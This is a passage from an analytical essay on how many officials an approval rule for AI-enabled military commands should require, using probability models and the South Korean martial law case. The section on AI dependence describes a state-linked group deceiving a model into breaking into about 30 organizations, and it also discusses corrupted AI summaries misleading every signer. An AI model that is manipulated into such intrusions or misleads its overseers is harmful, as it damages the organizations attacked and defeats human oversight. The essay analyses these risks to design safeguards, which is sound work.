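The top commanders may have acted alike partly because the president had a hand in choosing them. *South Korean ex-president Yoon Suk Yeol began preparations for martial law* (Yoon Min-sik, 2025) reports that special counsel Cho Eun-suk concluded that the president had begun preparing for martial law by October 2023, and that talks with generals laid the groundwork for choosing the martial law command. The Asia Business Daily's *Hwang Yuseong Appointed as Chief of Counterintelligence* shows that a reshuffle late that year promoted three of the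 five convicted commanders and gave them the commands they led on the night of martial law. The timing does not prove that loyalty to a plot got them promoted.

In the seven-signer example, the power to appoint signers strongly affects the risk of wrongful authorization. If a president fills three of the seven seats with people who would approve a wrongful command half the time, and the other four officials keep p = 5%, the probability of wrongful authorization under a 4-of-7 rule rises from 0.019% to 2.9%, about 150 times as high. If he fills all seven seats that way, the probability is 50%.

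The case also shows that p depends on the command as well as on the person. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not cooperate with orders to arrest lawmakers. Kwak Jong-keun, the special warfare commander, led troops into the Assembly. Three days later, he said he would refuse any such order in future, according to The Korea Herald's *South Korea Special Warfare Commander says no more martial law* (2024), but this was easy to promise because the attempt had already failed. A government that estimated p from small, routine requests would probably overestimate it for an order to shoot and underestimate it for a series of mild steps that have the same result.

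Many of those who resisted never openly refused. The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways* (2024) describes troops who reached the election commission and then stalled, partly by eating instant noodles at a convenience store. That account comes from an opposition lawmaker's press release, so it deserves some caution. An m-of-n rule that treated silence as refusal would suit people like them, because a frightened official could block a command by not answering in time.

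The commander with the longest sentence ran a counterintelligence agency, the kind that would normally investigate a captured signer. If he had been in charge of the security reviews in the earlier example, they would have been of little use.

### Reaching officials in time

A government could measure q, the probability that a signer is unavailable, more easily than anything else in the model. If it called each of the seven signers at a random time once a week for a year, it would have 364 results, enough to estimate a 10% rate to within about three percentage points, assuming the results are independent.

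Real systems may have short deadlines. *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a format for recording several people's approval of an AI agent's action. By default, all signatures must arrive within 15 minutes of the first. If signers take an average of 20 minutes to answer, as in the earlier exponential model, a 4-of-7 rule with that window would fail 29% of the time.

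Random calls would mostly measure signers' availability on ordinary days. The South Korean vote gives a rare figure for a crisis, since 190 of the Assembly's 300 members were in the chamber at about one in the morning, with soldiers in the building. If each signer had the same 37% chance of being absent, a 4-of-7 rule would have a 23% chance of lockout, compared with 0.27% in the running example. Some of the absent members may have stayed away by choice, but absence has the same effect on the approval rule whatever the reason.

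Plotters can also make signers unavailable on purpose. The convicted commanders had organized teams to arrest politicians, including the opposition leader. Won adds that the police chief received a list of politicians, journalists and judges to locate. A designer would most like to have legislators and judges as independent signers. If three of the seven signers were legislators or judges and plotters detained all three, any one absence among the other four would block a lawful command, such as an order to recall the weapons. At q = 10%, the chance of at least one such absence is 34%.

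Assassination is too rare to affect q much on a typical day. Four American presidents have been assassinated since 1789, about one every 59 years. If a successor is in place within a day, the office is empty for this reason about 0.005% of the time. The risk matters in the hours after an attack, or if one attack kills several signers. House members are harder to replace than presidents because only voters can fill an empty seat. Since 2005, federal law has required special elections within 49 days if more than 100 seats are vacant, but an urgent command would need approval far sooner.

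Governments plan for such losses by naming successors in advance, and a legislature could give each signer an alternate. Alternates would change the best threshold. Suppose either member of a pair can approve, and each person still has p = 5% and q = 10%. The pair is unavailable only 1% of the time, but an attacker has two people to try, so the chance of capturing the pair's approval is 9.75%. Under a 4-of-7 rule with R = 10, adding alternates raises total harm from 0.47 to 2.48. If the legislature also raises the threshold to five, total harm falls to 0.16, so alternates are a good idea only with the higher threshold.

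### The cost ratio for each type of command

The frequencies and harms that make up R depend on the type of command. The next table gives an example for the seven officials. All its numbers except those in the last two columns are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

| Command | Wrongful attempts | Harm if one succeeds | Urgent lawful commands | Harm if one fails | R | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
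| Recall or disarm weapons | One in 20 years | 100 | One in 10 years | 1,000 | 0.05 | 3 |
| Strike a target abroad | One in 20 years | 1,000 | One a year | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| Use force inside the country | One in 40 years | 100,000 | One in 10 years | 100 | 250 | 5 |
| Change the system's goals or approval rule | One in 20 years | 1,000,000 | One a year | 1 | 50,000 | 6 |

The ratios differ by a factor of a million, but the best threshold moves by only three signers because R enters the formula only through its logarithm.

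The South Korean case gives a crude estimate of the rate of wrongful attempts at home, because Yoon's martial law was the country's first in some 40 years. If wrongful attempts happen at random, one in 40 years is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in eight years and one in nearly 800 (a 90% range). In the third row of the table, R would then lie between about 13 and 1,200, and the best threshold would be four or five. South Korea is in the sample only because it had an attempt, so this estimate could be too high. Forethought notes that coups have traditionally been rare in stable democracies but expects advanced AI to make them more likely, so past rates could be too low as a guide to the future.

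It is also unclear when an attempt begins. If the special counsel is right, Yoon's attempt lasted about 14 months, which gave him time to arrange who would be in command. A court has found that he also tried to create a reason for martial law by sending drones over North Korea, though he denies the connection and plans to appeal. Signers who see a real emergency on the news may approve a command in good faith, even if the person asking for approval caused it.

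The rate of lawful commands should be easier to find because agencies can count their own, but the counts are unlikely to become public. Forethought mentions reports that the American military has used Anthropic's Claude models in the raid on Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro and for targeting in Iran. It also says that AI companies' government contracts often forbid them to retain any data. It proposes that agencies log all their use of AI and that the law treat the logs as federal records. Agencies could then use the logs to estimate the lawful half of R with little extra work.

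Someone has to define a command before commands can be counted. In an article for the Modern War Institute, a research center at the US Military Academy, Burak Oktenli points out that an autonomous system may string together hundreds of small decisions a minute, each harmless by itself. No group of officials could approve them one by one. If they approve a whole mission instead, a plotter may be able to hide the harmful part in the details. Oktenli wants the level of human involvement to depend on what the action could damage. A system might gather sensor data without approval, but would need a person's explicit approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

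### What AI adds to the dependence

Officials who approve AI commands will probably use AI to understand them. If all seven read a summary from the same system, anyone who corrupts that system can mislead them all. Suppose this happens in 1% of wrongful attempts, and that each official then has a 50% chance of approving. The overall chance that a given official approves a wrongful command rises only from 5% to 5.45%, which would be hard to detect by testing officials individually. But when the system is corrupted, four or more of the seven approve half the time. The chance of wrongful authorization under a 4-of-7 rule is then 0.52%, about 27 times what it would be without corruption.

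Attackers have already deceived an AI system in roughly this way. Oktenli describes an attack disclosed in November 2025, in which a state-linked group convinced a model that it was taking part in an authorized defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of the work of breaking into about 30 organizations. He concludes that permission to act should come from a mechanism outside the model that an attacker can't influence by argument. That protects the count of approvals, but what the model writes could still mislead the officials who read it.

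The signers will also share a system for proving who they are. Schrock's proposal requires each approval to come from a different person with a different device key, partly so that one key can't count under two names. It doesn't check whether two approvers have the same boss or rely on the same briefing. Its checks all depend on one directory of approvers, and an attacker who could add names and keys to it might not need to capture anyone. The proposal lists tired approvers, rubber-stamping and giving different approvers different information among its security concerns.

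Its ordered mode would create dependence by design, because approvers sign in a fixed sequence and each one knows that the previous ones have approved. This suits an escalation chain. But suppose three officials must all sign, the first has a 5% chance of capture, and each of the others has a 50% chance of approving because a colleague did. A wrongful command is then approved 1.25% of the time, 100 times as often as if all three decided independently at 5%.

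AI could also raise p by writing arguments that persuade signers. Forethought lists persuasion among the abilities of advanced AI that could help a small group seize power. An official asked to approve an unlawful strike also has her training, her colleagues and the risk of prison to consider, so arguments alone may not move her far. But even a small increase in p matters in the model. If persuasion doubled p to 10%, wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 would be 14 times as likely. The same program could also write to all seven signers, and an argument that persuades one may persuade several.

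Some governments may be tempted to make AI systems signers because the systems are available at any hour. Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so a forged message that fools one copy will probably fool the rest. If seven copies with p = 5% always erred together, they would approve 5% of wrongful commands at any threshold, about 260 times the rate for seven independent signers under a 4-of-7 rule.

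Suppose the seven signers are four officials and three copies of one model, the copies are always available, and an attacker has a 5% chance of fooling all three together. Under 4-of-7, an attacker who fools the copies needs only one official, so the probability of wrongful authorization is 0.93%. With R = 10, total harm is 9.3. If the three copies count as a single signer and the rule is 3-of-5, total harm falls to 1.5. Four officials without any AI have a total harm of 5.7 under their best rule, 3-of-4. An AI signer can therefore help, as long as all of its copies share one vote.

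Different models are not fully independent either. Li and Hai found correlated errors across their 28 models, but these were ordinary mistakes on questions not designed to fool them. Simulations by He and Yu suggest that sharing a source matters more than sharing a model. Forethought wants militaries to buy AI from several independent providers. This would help against a hidden flaw or a secret loyalty in one company's model, but less against a forged report that all the models read.

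### What American rules require

American rules on autonomous weapons barely address how many people must approve a command. As Oktenli explains, the main rule, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it does not supply a mechanism. One person's judgment could be enough. The directive does require several senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but those approvals cover the weapon, not the orders it later receives.

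The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 directs the department to develop standard ways to assess AI models and to set up senior governance for advanced AI. Oktenli's account of the act mentions no requirement that more than one person approve a command. Forethought says there are no specific regulations for general-purpose AI in the military, although such systems could eventually command entire battalions.

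The best-known American example of approval by more than one person is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, which Schrock cites as a model for AI agents. His proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and governments don't have to use it, but it is the most concrete description of how software might apply an m-of-n rule to AI actions. A policy lists the eligible approvers and their roles, the number required and the time allowed. If any approval is missing or faulty, the system does nothing.

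The system described in the draft would also produce some of the missing data. Approvers sign their refusals, so the record separates people who said no from people who never answered. If the system also stored expired requests, a government could estimate q from actual use instead of drills and see which officials tend to refuse together.

### The inputs and their sources

The table rates each source by how useful it would be to a legislature choosing a threshold for AI commands. This is a harder test than whether the source achieves its original purpose.

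| Input | Best available source | What it provides | Quality for this purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture (p), by bribery or divided loyalty | Herbig, with ODNI for the number of cleared people | About one known spy a year per three million cleared people | Poor. It counts all cleared people, not those whom a recruiter approached |
| Capture (p), by orders from above | The Korea Times and Won | Who obeyed and who resisted on one night | Poor. One country, and no full list of who received orders |
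| How long a capture lasts | Herbig | 34 of 48 successful recent spies lasted at least a year | Fair for spies, unknown for domestic plots |
| Unavailability (q), ordinary days | Random calls to the signers | Nothing public yet | Potentially good, and cheap |
| Unavailability (q), crisis | South Korean Assembly vote | 37% absent | Poor. One vote, and some absences may have been deliberate |
| Vacancies | GAO | Less than 4% of nuclear staff removed per year | Fair, but from 1992 |
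| Rate of wrongful attempts | South Korea's record of martial law | One in about 40 years | Very poor. One event, in a country chosen because it had one |
| Rate of lawful urgent commands | Agencies' own logs | Nothing public | Potentially good |
| Harm of each failure | None | A legislature's judgment | No data can settle it |
| Dependence, ordinary absences | Ma and Kvarfordt's reactor records | Correlation of roughly 0.017 | Good for equipment, weak for people |
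| Dependence, capture | Herbig and the South Korean case | Signs that friends, colleagues and joint appointees fail together | Poor. It gives a direction but no size |
| Dependence among AI signers | Li and Hai | Correlated errors among 28 models | Fair for honest mistakes, poor for attacks |

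## How can a threshold be chosen when the probabilities are guesses?

A government that has had signers for a few years can also look at its own record. It will probably have caught no signer approving a wrongful command, but that doesn't show that p is tiny.

Suppose the seven officials serve for five years without a known capture, which makes 35 official-years. If each had an 8.2% chance of capture every year, independently of the others, a record with no captures would still occur one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence, the record therefore rules out only annual rates above 8.2%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gave surgeons a shortcut for this calculation, because many were reporting series of operations without a death. After n cases with no event, the upper limit is about 3/n if n is more than 30. For the officials,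 this gives 3/35, or 8.6%.

The record is even weaker evidence about joint capture. Each year gives only one observation of whether one event captured all seven officials together, so there are five observations instead of 35. Five clean years are compatible with an annual chance of such an event as high as 45%. Getting that limit below 0.5% would take about 600 clean years.

The 8.2% limit may also be too low, for two reasons. First, if security reviews find only half of all captures, the limit doubles to about 16%. Second, p is the chance of capture when someone attempts a wrongful command, so a record with no attempts provides no evidence about p. If there was one attempt and all seven officials resisted, p could still be as high as 35%.

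### An upper limit is not an estimate

Putting the upper limit into the formula isn't always cautious, because a pessimistic estimate of an error rate can make a danger look smaller. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) gives an example. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Three divided by 13,000 gives an upper limit of 0.023% for the false-positive rate. With that rate, the chance that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the paper's best estimate of the rate.

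Similarly, a pessimistic p leads to a higher threshold, which blocks more lawful commands, so it protects against only one of the two failures.

Winkler and colleagues recommend using the whole range of plausible rates, weighted by how likely each one is. For the officials, one can start by treating every annual rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then update on the 35 clean official-years. The average rate is then 2.7%. The chance that at least four of the seven are captured in the coming year depends heavily on how one uses this result:

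| What goes into the calculation | Chance of four or more captures in a year |
|---|---|
| The average rate, 2.7% | 0.0017% |
| The whole range of rates | 0.028% |
| The upper limit, 8.2% | 0.13% |

Using the whole range of rates gives a figure 16 times the one for the average rate, because all seven officials share the same unknown rate. The middle row uses the beta-binomial model again.

Another standard starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, gives an average rate of 1.4% instead of 2.7%. Winkler and colleagues object to both assumptions because both put half of the starting probability on rates above 50%, which nobody believes. They prefer to start from real prior knowledge. In their main example, 167 patients had taken a new drug without a serious reaction, so the shortcut gave an upper limit of 1.8%. When they took account of the older drug's known risk of 0.15%, the limit fell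 to 0.11%. There is no prior evidence this good for signers.

Using several upper limits at once is worse because the pessimism compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Judged separately, each official's five clean years allow an annual capture rate of up to 45%. If all seven had that rate, four or more would be captured in 39% of years. But all seven rates being that high is far less likely than one being that high.

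A longer record may help less than expected. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) looks for the lowest confidence an assessor could reasonably have in a program, given a few limited beliefs about it. If the results of successive runs may depend on one another, failure-free runs can eventually lower that minimum, because a program that is not quite good enough could also produce them. A related paper, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), defends the method even when it leaves the assessor with no confidence, since the evidence has then failed to rule out the bad case. Years under the same peaceful government resemble one another closely, so officials may learn little more from twenty of them than from five.

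### Running the formula over ranges

Nobody can determine p or R precisely, so the table shows how much the best threshold for the seven officials depends on them when q is 10%.

| | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| p = 5% | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| p = 10% | 5 | 5 | 6 |

The best threshold ranges from three to six. The formula is less sensitive to q. With p at 5% and R at 10, a threshold of four is best for any q from 5% to 20%.

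The next table shows how much harm a wrong choice of threshold does, in the same units as before, where blocking every lawful command counts as 100. The calculation holds the harm from blocked commands fixed, so R varies only with the harm from wrongful attempts. The average covers all nine combinations of p and R. Regret is the extra harm compared with the best threshold for the true values, and the last column gives the largest regret among the nine.

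| Threshold m | p = 1%, R = 10 | p = 5%, R = 100 | p = 10%, R = 1,000 | Average | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.05 | 37.6 | 2,569 | 364 | 2,554 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 2.2 | 273 | 36.3 | 257 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 20.2 | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| 6 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 15.6 | 15.0 | 14.9 |
| 7 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.2 | 52.1 |

Officials who minimize average harm would choose five. Those who took the middle values as their best guess would choose four, and their average harm would be more than seven times as high. Across the nine combinations, choosing five instead of four adds at most 2.3 units of harm, while choosing four instead of five can add about 253. If there is even a 1% chance that p is 10% and R is 1,000, five has the lower average harm, however likely each of the other combinations is.

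Officials who want the best worst-case outcome would choose six. The highest values of p, q and R are the worst at every threshold, so this amounts to using the formula with the most pessimistic inputs. The result therefore depends on the upper limits chosen for the ranges. The choice becomes five if R cannot exceed 700, or if R can reach 1,000 but q might be as high as 20%.

Minimizing the largest regret gives a threshold of five. Five is never more than 4.6 units worse than the best choice, while six can be 14.9 units worse and four can be 257. This method doesn't account for how likely each combination is, but it includes the losses from excessive caution, which the worst-case method largely leaves out.

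*Minimax design of two-state k-out-of-n systems* (Kouikoglou and Phillis, 1993) applies the worst-case approach to systems whose parts can fail in two ways with imprecisely known probabilities. It looks for a saddle point, where the designer cannot reduce the loss by changing k and an imagined opponent cannot increase it by changing the probabilities. In the paper's example, the design was robust to the uncertainty. Later engineering work on redundancy, such as *On the optimal redundancy allocation for multi-state series–parallel systems under epistemic uncertainty*, also assumes that designers know only upper and lower bounds, but looks for designs that do well at both ends of the range.

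A common cause again adds almost the same harm at every threshold. If one event captures all seven officials in 0.1% of attempts, the regrets barely change, but worst-case total harm is 120 units with five approvals and 116 with six.

### A plotter who chooses

Using a range for p still assumes that capture, like a pump failure, has a fixed but unknown rate. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) argues that this is a mistake when the danger comes from people who watch the defender and gather information before deciding what to do.

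In one example, a terrorist can attempt plan A, which has a 30% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. Defenders can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both. If the terrorist knows only these odds, he will choose B, so the defenders would protect against B. But if he can find out in advance whether B will work, he switches to A the 40% of the time that B would fail. Protecting against B alone then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while protecting against both saves 576,000. The defenders estimated the chances of success correctly but left out what the terrorist would learn before choosing.

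Brown and Cox also describe an attacker who reads the defenders' ranking of likely attacks and avoids those at the top because they are probably well guarded, which makes the ranking wrong. A National Academies committee similarly advised the US Department of Homeland Security to model terrorists as intelligent adversaries.

In the simplest version of this problem, some officials are easier to capture than others. This inequality alone does not help the plotter. Hoeffding notes in *On the Distribution of the Number of Successes in Independent Trials* that, for a given average probability, the number of successes varies most when every trial has the same chance. If all seven officials have a 5% chance of capture, the probability of wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 is 0.019%. If two have a 15% chance and the other five have 1%, the average is still 5%, but the probability of wrongful authorization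 falls to 0.0025%.

The danger is that some officials are easier to capture than the government believes. Suppose three of the seven are in debt or devoted to the plotter, who knows it, and each has a 30% chance of capture. The other four are still at 5%. The chance of wrongful authorization under 4-of-7 is now 0.79%, about 41 times what it was when all seven were at 5%. If any refusal would expose the plot, the plotter would approach the three weak officials first. Every approval after the third would have to come from someone with a 5% chance of capture, so moving from 4-of-7 to 5-of-7 makes this plan one-twentieth as likely to succeed.

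The plotter can also choose when to act. Suppose each official's chance of capture is 3% on nine days in ten and 23% on the other day in ten, perhaps because of a scandal or an emergency, so the average is still 5%. Under 4-of-7, attempts on random days succeed 0.54% of the time, but a plotter who waits for a bad day succeeds 5.4% of the time, about 280 times the rate given by the simple formula. Against that plotter, the best threshold is five if R is 10 and all seven if R is 1,000.

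### Buying a committee

If a plotter uses bribes, the chance of capture depends on the approval rule. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) shows that a committee need not cost more to corrupt than one person. Suppose a plotter promises each of the seven officials a small sum for approving, plus full compensation for the harm the command does her if her approval is decisive. Each official is better off approving, whatever she expects the others to do. If all seven approve under a 4-of-7 rule, no single approval is decisive because the other six are enough, so the plotter pays only the small sums.

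This result holds for any majority rule short of unanimity. Under 7-of-7, every approval is decisive, so the plotter has to pay everyone in full. The result also assumes that the plotter can see who approved and that the officials care only about the outcome. Capture is no longer nearly free if approving troubles the officials' consciences or puts them at risk of prison, or if they can make agreements with one another.

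Signed approvals therefore let a court hold each official responsible, but they also let a plotter check that he got the approvals he paid for. Dal Bó finds secrecy most useful when members care mainly about the outcome, and less useful when they also lose something by voting the wrong way, whatever the outcome. The second case probably describes an official who approves an unlawful attack, which is an argument for keeping signatures.

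Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, find that bribing more voters than necessary can save money even when offers can't depend on how others vote. In their example, two of three members must approve, and the buyer knows only that each member's dislike of the proposal is between 0 and 1 unit. Guaranteeing success by bribing two members costs 2 units, while bribing all three costs just over 0.89, because each member knows her vote is less likely to matter and accepts less.

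Louis-Sidois and Musolff also find that enlarging the committee and the threshold together raises the cost of capture less than proportionally. A legislature worried about bribery should therefore not count on a gain like the one in the binomial model, where going from 4-of-7 to 8-of-14 cuts the risk more than 2,000-fold. But raising the threshold alone does raise the cost when more than half of the members must approve, so the case for 5-of-7 over 4-of-7 still stands. They also cite earlier studies in which buyers capture committees cheaply by approaching members one at a time, which is a reason to have officials decide simultaneously.

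### Replacing the signers who refuse

The most serious problem for the formula is a plotter who controls appointments, since he can dismiss anyone who refuses. South Korea may offer an example. Asia Business Daily's *Shin Won-sik* reports testimony by Shin, who was defense minister before Kim Yong-hyun, that President Yoon had twice hinted at martial law, that Shin had clearly opposed it, and that only Kim supported it. Yang reports in *The Fourth Defense Minister Under the Current Administration* that Shin left the post less than a year after his appointment.

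Prosecutors say Yoon discussed emergency powers with both men at a dinner in March 2024, but the motive for the change of minister is uncertain. Financial News (2026) reports that Shin, testifying at Yoon's appeal, rejected a suggested link to martial law as "unreasonable by common sense".

Suppose a plotter replaces some of the seven officials with loyalists who are certain to approve, and each remaining official still has a 5% chance of capture. The table gives the probability of wrongful authorization.

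| Loyalists installed | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 | 6-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019% | 0.0006% | 0.00001% |
| One | 0.22% | 0.009% | 0.0002% |
| Two | 2.3% | 0.12% | 0.003% |
| Three | 18.5% | 1.4% | 0.05% |
| Four | 100% | 14.3% | 0.7% |

Each replacement makes a wrongful authorization roughly ten times as likely or more, until the loyalists reach the threshold themselves.

If plotters with this power make 2% of all attempts and can install at most three loyalists, the best threshold is five for R = 10 and six for R = 1,000. If they can replace everyone, no threshold brings wrongful authorization below 2%. The remedy is to make replacement harder, for example by requiring six of the existing signers to approve any change to the list. A waiting period before a new signer's approval counts would also help, but the empty seat would raise q until then. The wait would not stop a plotter willing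 to prepare for 14 months, as the special counsel says Yoon did.

If a plotter knows which officials are weak, waits for a bad day or installs three loyalists, the best threshold rises from four to five when R is 10, and from five to six or seven when R is 1,000. The direction of the change is fairly reliable. The probabilities are much less so, since the same nominal p of 5% gives a probability anywhere from 0.0025% to 5.4% under 4-of-7, even if no signer is replaced.

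### Should anyone use numbers at all?

A legislature might reasonably decide not to calculate anything, because a figure such as 0.019% looks like a measurement but is a guess raised to the fourth power, which magnifies any error in p.

Experts may not be able to improve on these guesses. Brown and Cox point out that expert panels disagree, that nobody can reproduce their estimates independently, and that research has found experts slightly less accurate than random guessing at predicting the actions of political leaders and fighters. In a response to their critics, they add that an attacker who uses the defenders' estimate can make it less accurate than a random guess.

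Past data can mislead too. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B only 11%, even though B works better for both elite attackers (91% against 50%) and ordinary ones (10% against 5%). A's overall rate is higher only because elite attackers had nearly always used it. Strengthening defenses against A because of that rate would push both groups toward B, which works better for them.

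People may also pick the numbers to fit a rule they already want. An official who wants a 3-of-7 rule can assume p = 1% and R = 10, and one who wants 6-of-7 can assume p = 10% and R = 1,000. Both calculations would be correct, and neither set of inputs is absurd.

A legislature that picks 4-of-7 without calculating, because it feels balanced, is still relying on guesses about the probabilities. If q is 10% and R is 100, four is the best choice only if p is between about 0.9% and 5.3%. With that calculation, someone who thinks p is 10% can dispute the range instead of arguing about whether four sounds like enough people.

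The reply works less well for rules that serve other purposes. A legislature might require one approval from each party because neither would accept less, and that choice implies no value of p. The reply also doesn't show that the implied guesses are any good. But it is a strong answer to anyone who defends a specific threshold on safety grounds while rejecting all estimates.

Specialists on terrorism have had much the same argument. Rios and Rios Insua describe one side as defending standard tools such as event trees, which assign a probability to each step of an attack, and the other, including Brown and Cox, as objecting to treating terrorists' actions like random accidents. Brown and Cox propose a mathematical alternative, in which analysts list the probabilities that an attacker's possible information could produce and choose the defense that minimizes the greatest expected loss over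 that list. For signers, this is the worst-case method with the range of p widened to include bad days and hidden weaknesses.

### Reporting the result

An honest report would give ranges for the guesses and state the risk from shared causes separately. For the seven officials, it might say that p is probably between 1% and 10%, q is about 10% and R is between 10 and 1,000. The best threshold is then between three and six, and a threshold of five is never more than 4.6 units worse than the best one. Separate captures would defeat 5-of-7 in fewer than 0.02% of attempts. But if a shared cause could capture everyone in one attempt in 200, the report should give the risk as about 0.5% and note that no threshold reduces it. Giving only the 0.02% would make the rule look 25 times safer than it is.

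The report should also show how the rule does in specific situations, which requires no probabilities:

| Scenario | 4-of-7 | 5-of-7 | 6-of-7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged briefing deceives three officials, and a fourth takes a bribe | Fails | Holds | Holds |
| The president installs three loyalists, and two other officials obey him | Fails | Fails | Holds |
| A corrupted AI summary deceives all seven | Fails | Fails | Fails |
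| Plotters detain two officials, and the government needs to recall its weapons | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Plotters detain two officials, a third is out of reach, and the government needs to recall its weapons | Holds | Fails | Fails |

Legislators can understand this table without statistics and add scenarios of their own. Officials can rehearse some of the scenarios in what the National Academies committee calls red-team exercises, in which one group plays the attacker. A red team might find a route of attack that nobody had listed, such as an assistant who holds a signer's device. However, each rule in the table fails in three of the five scenarios, so the legislature still has to judge which scenarios are most likely and which would do the most harm.
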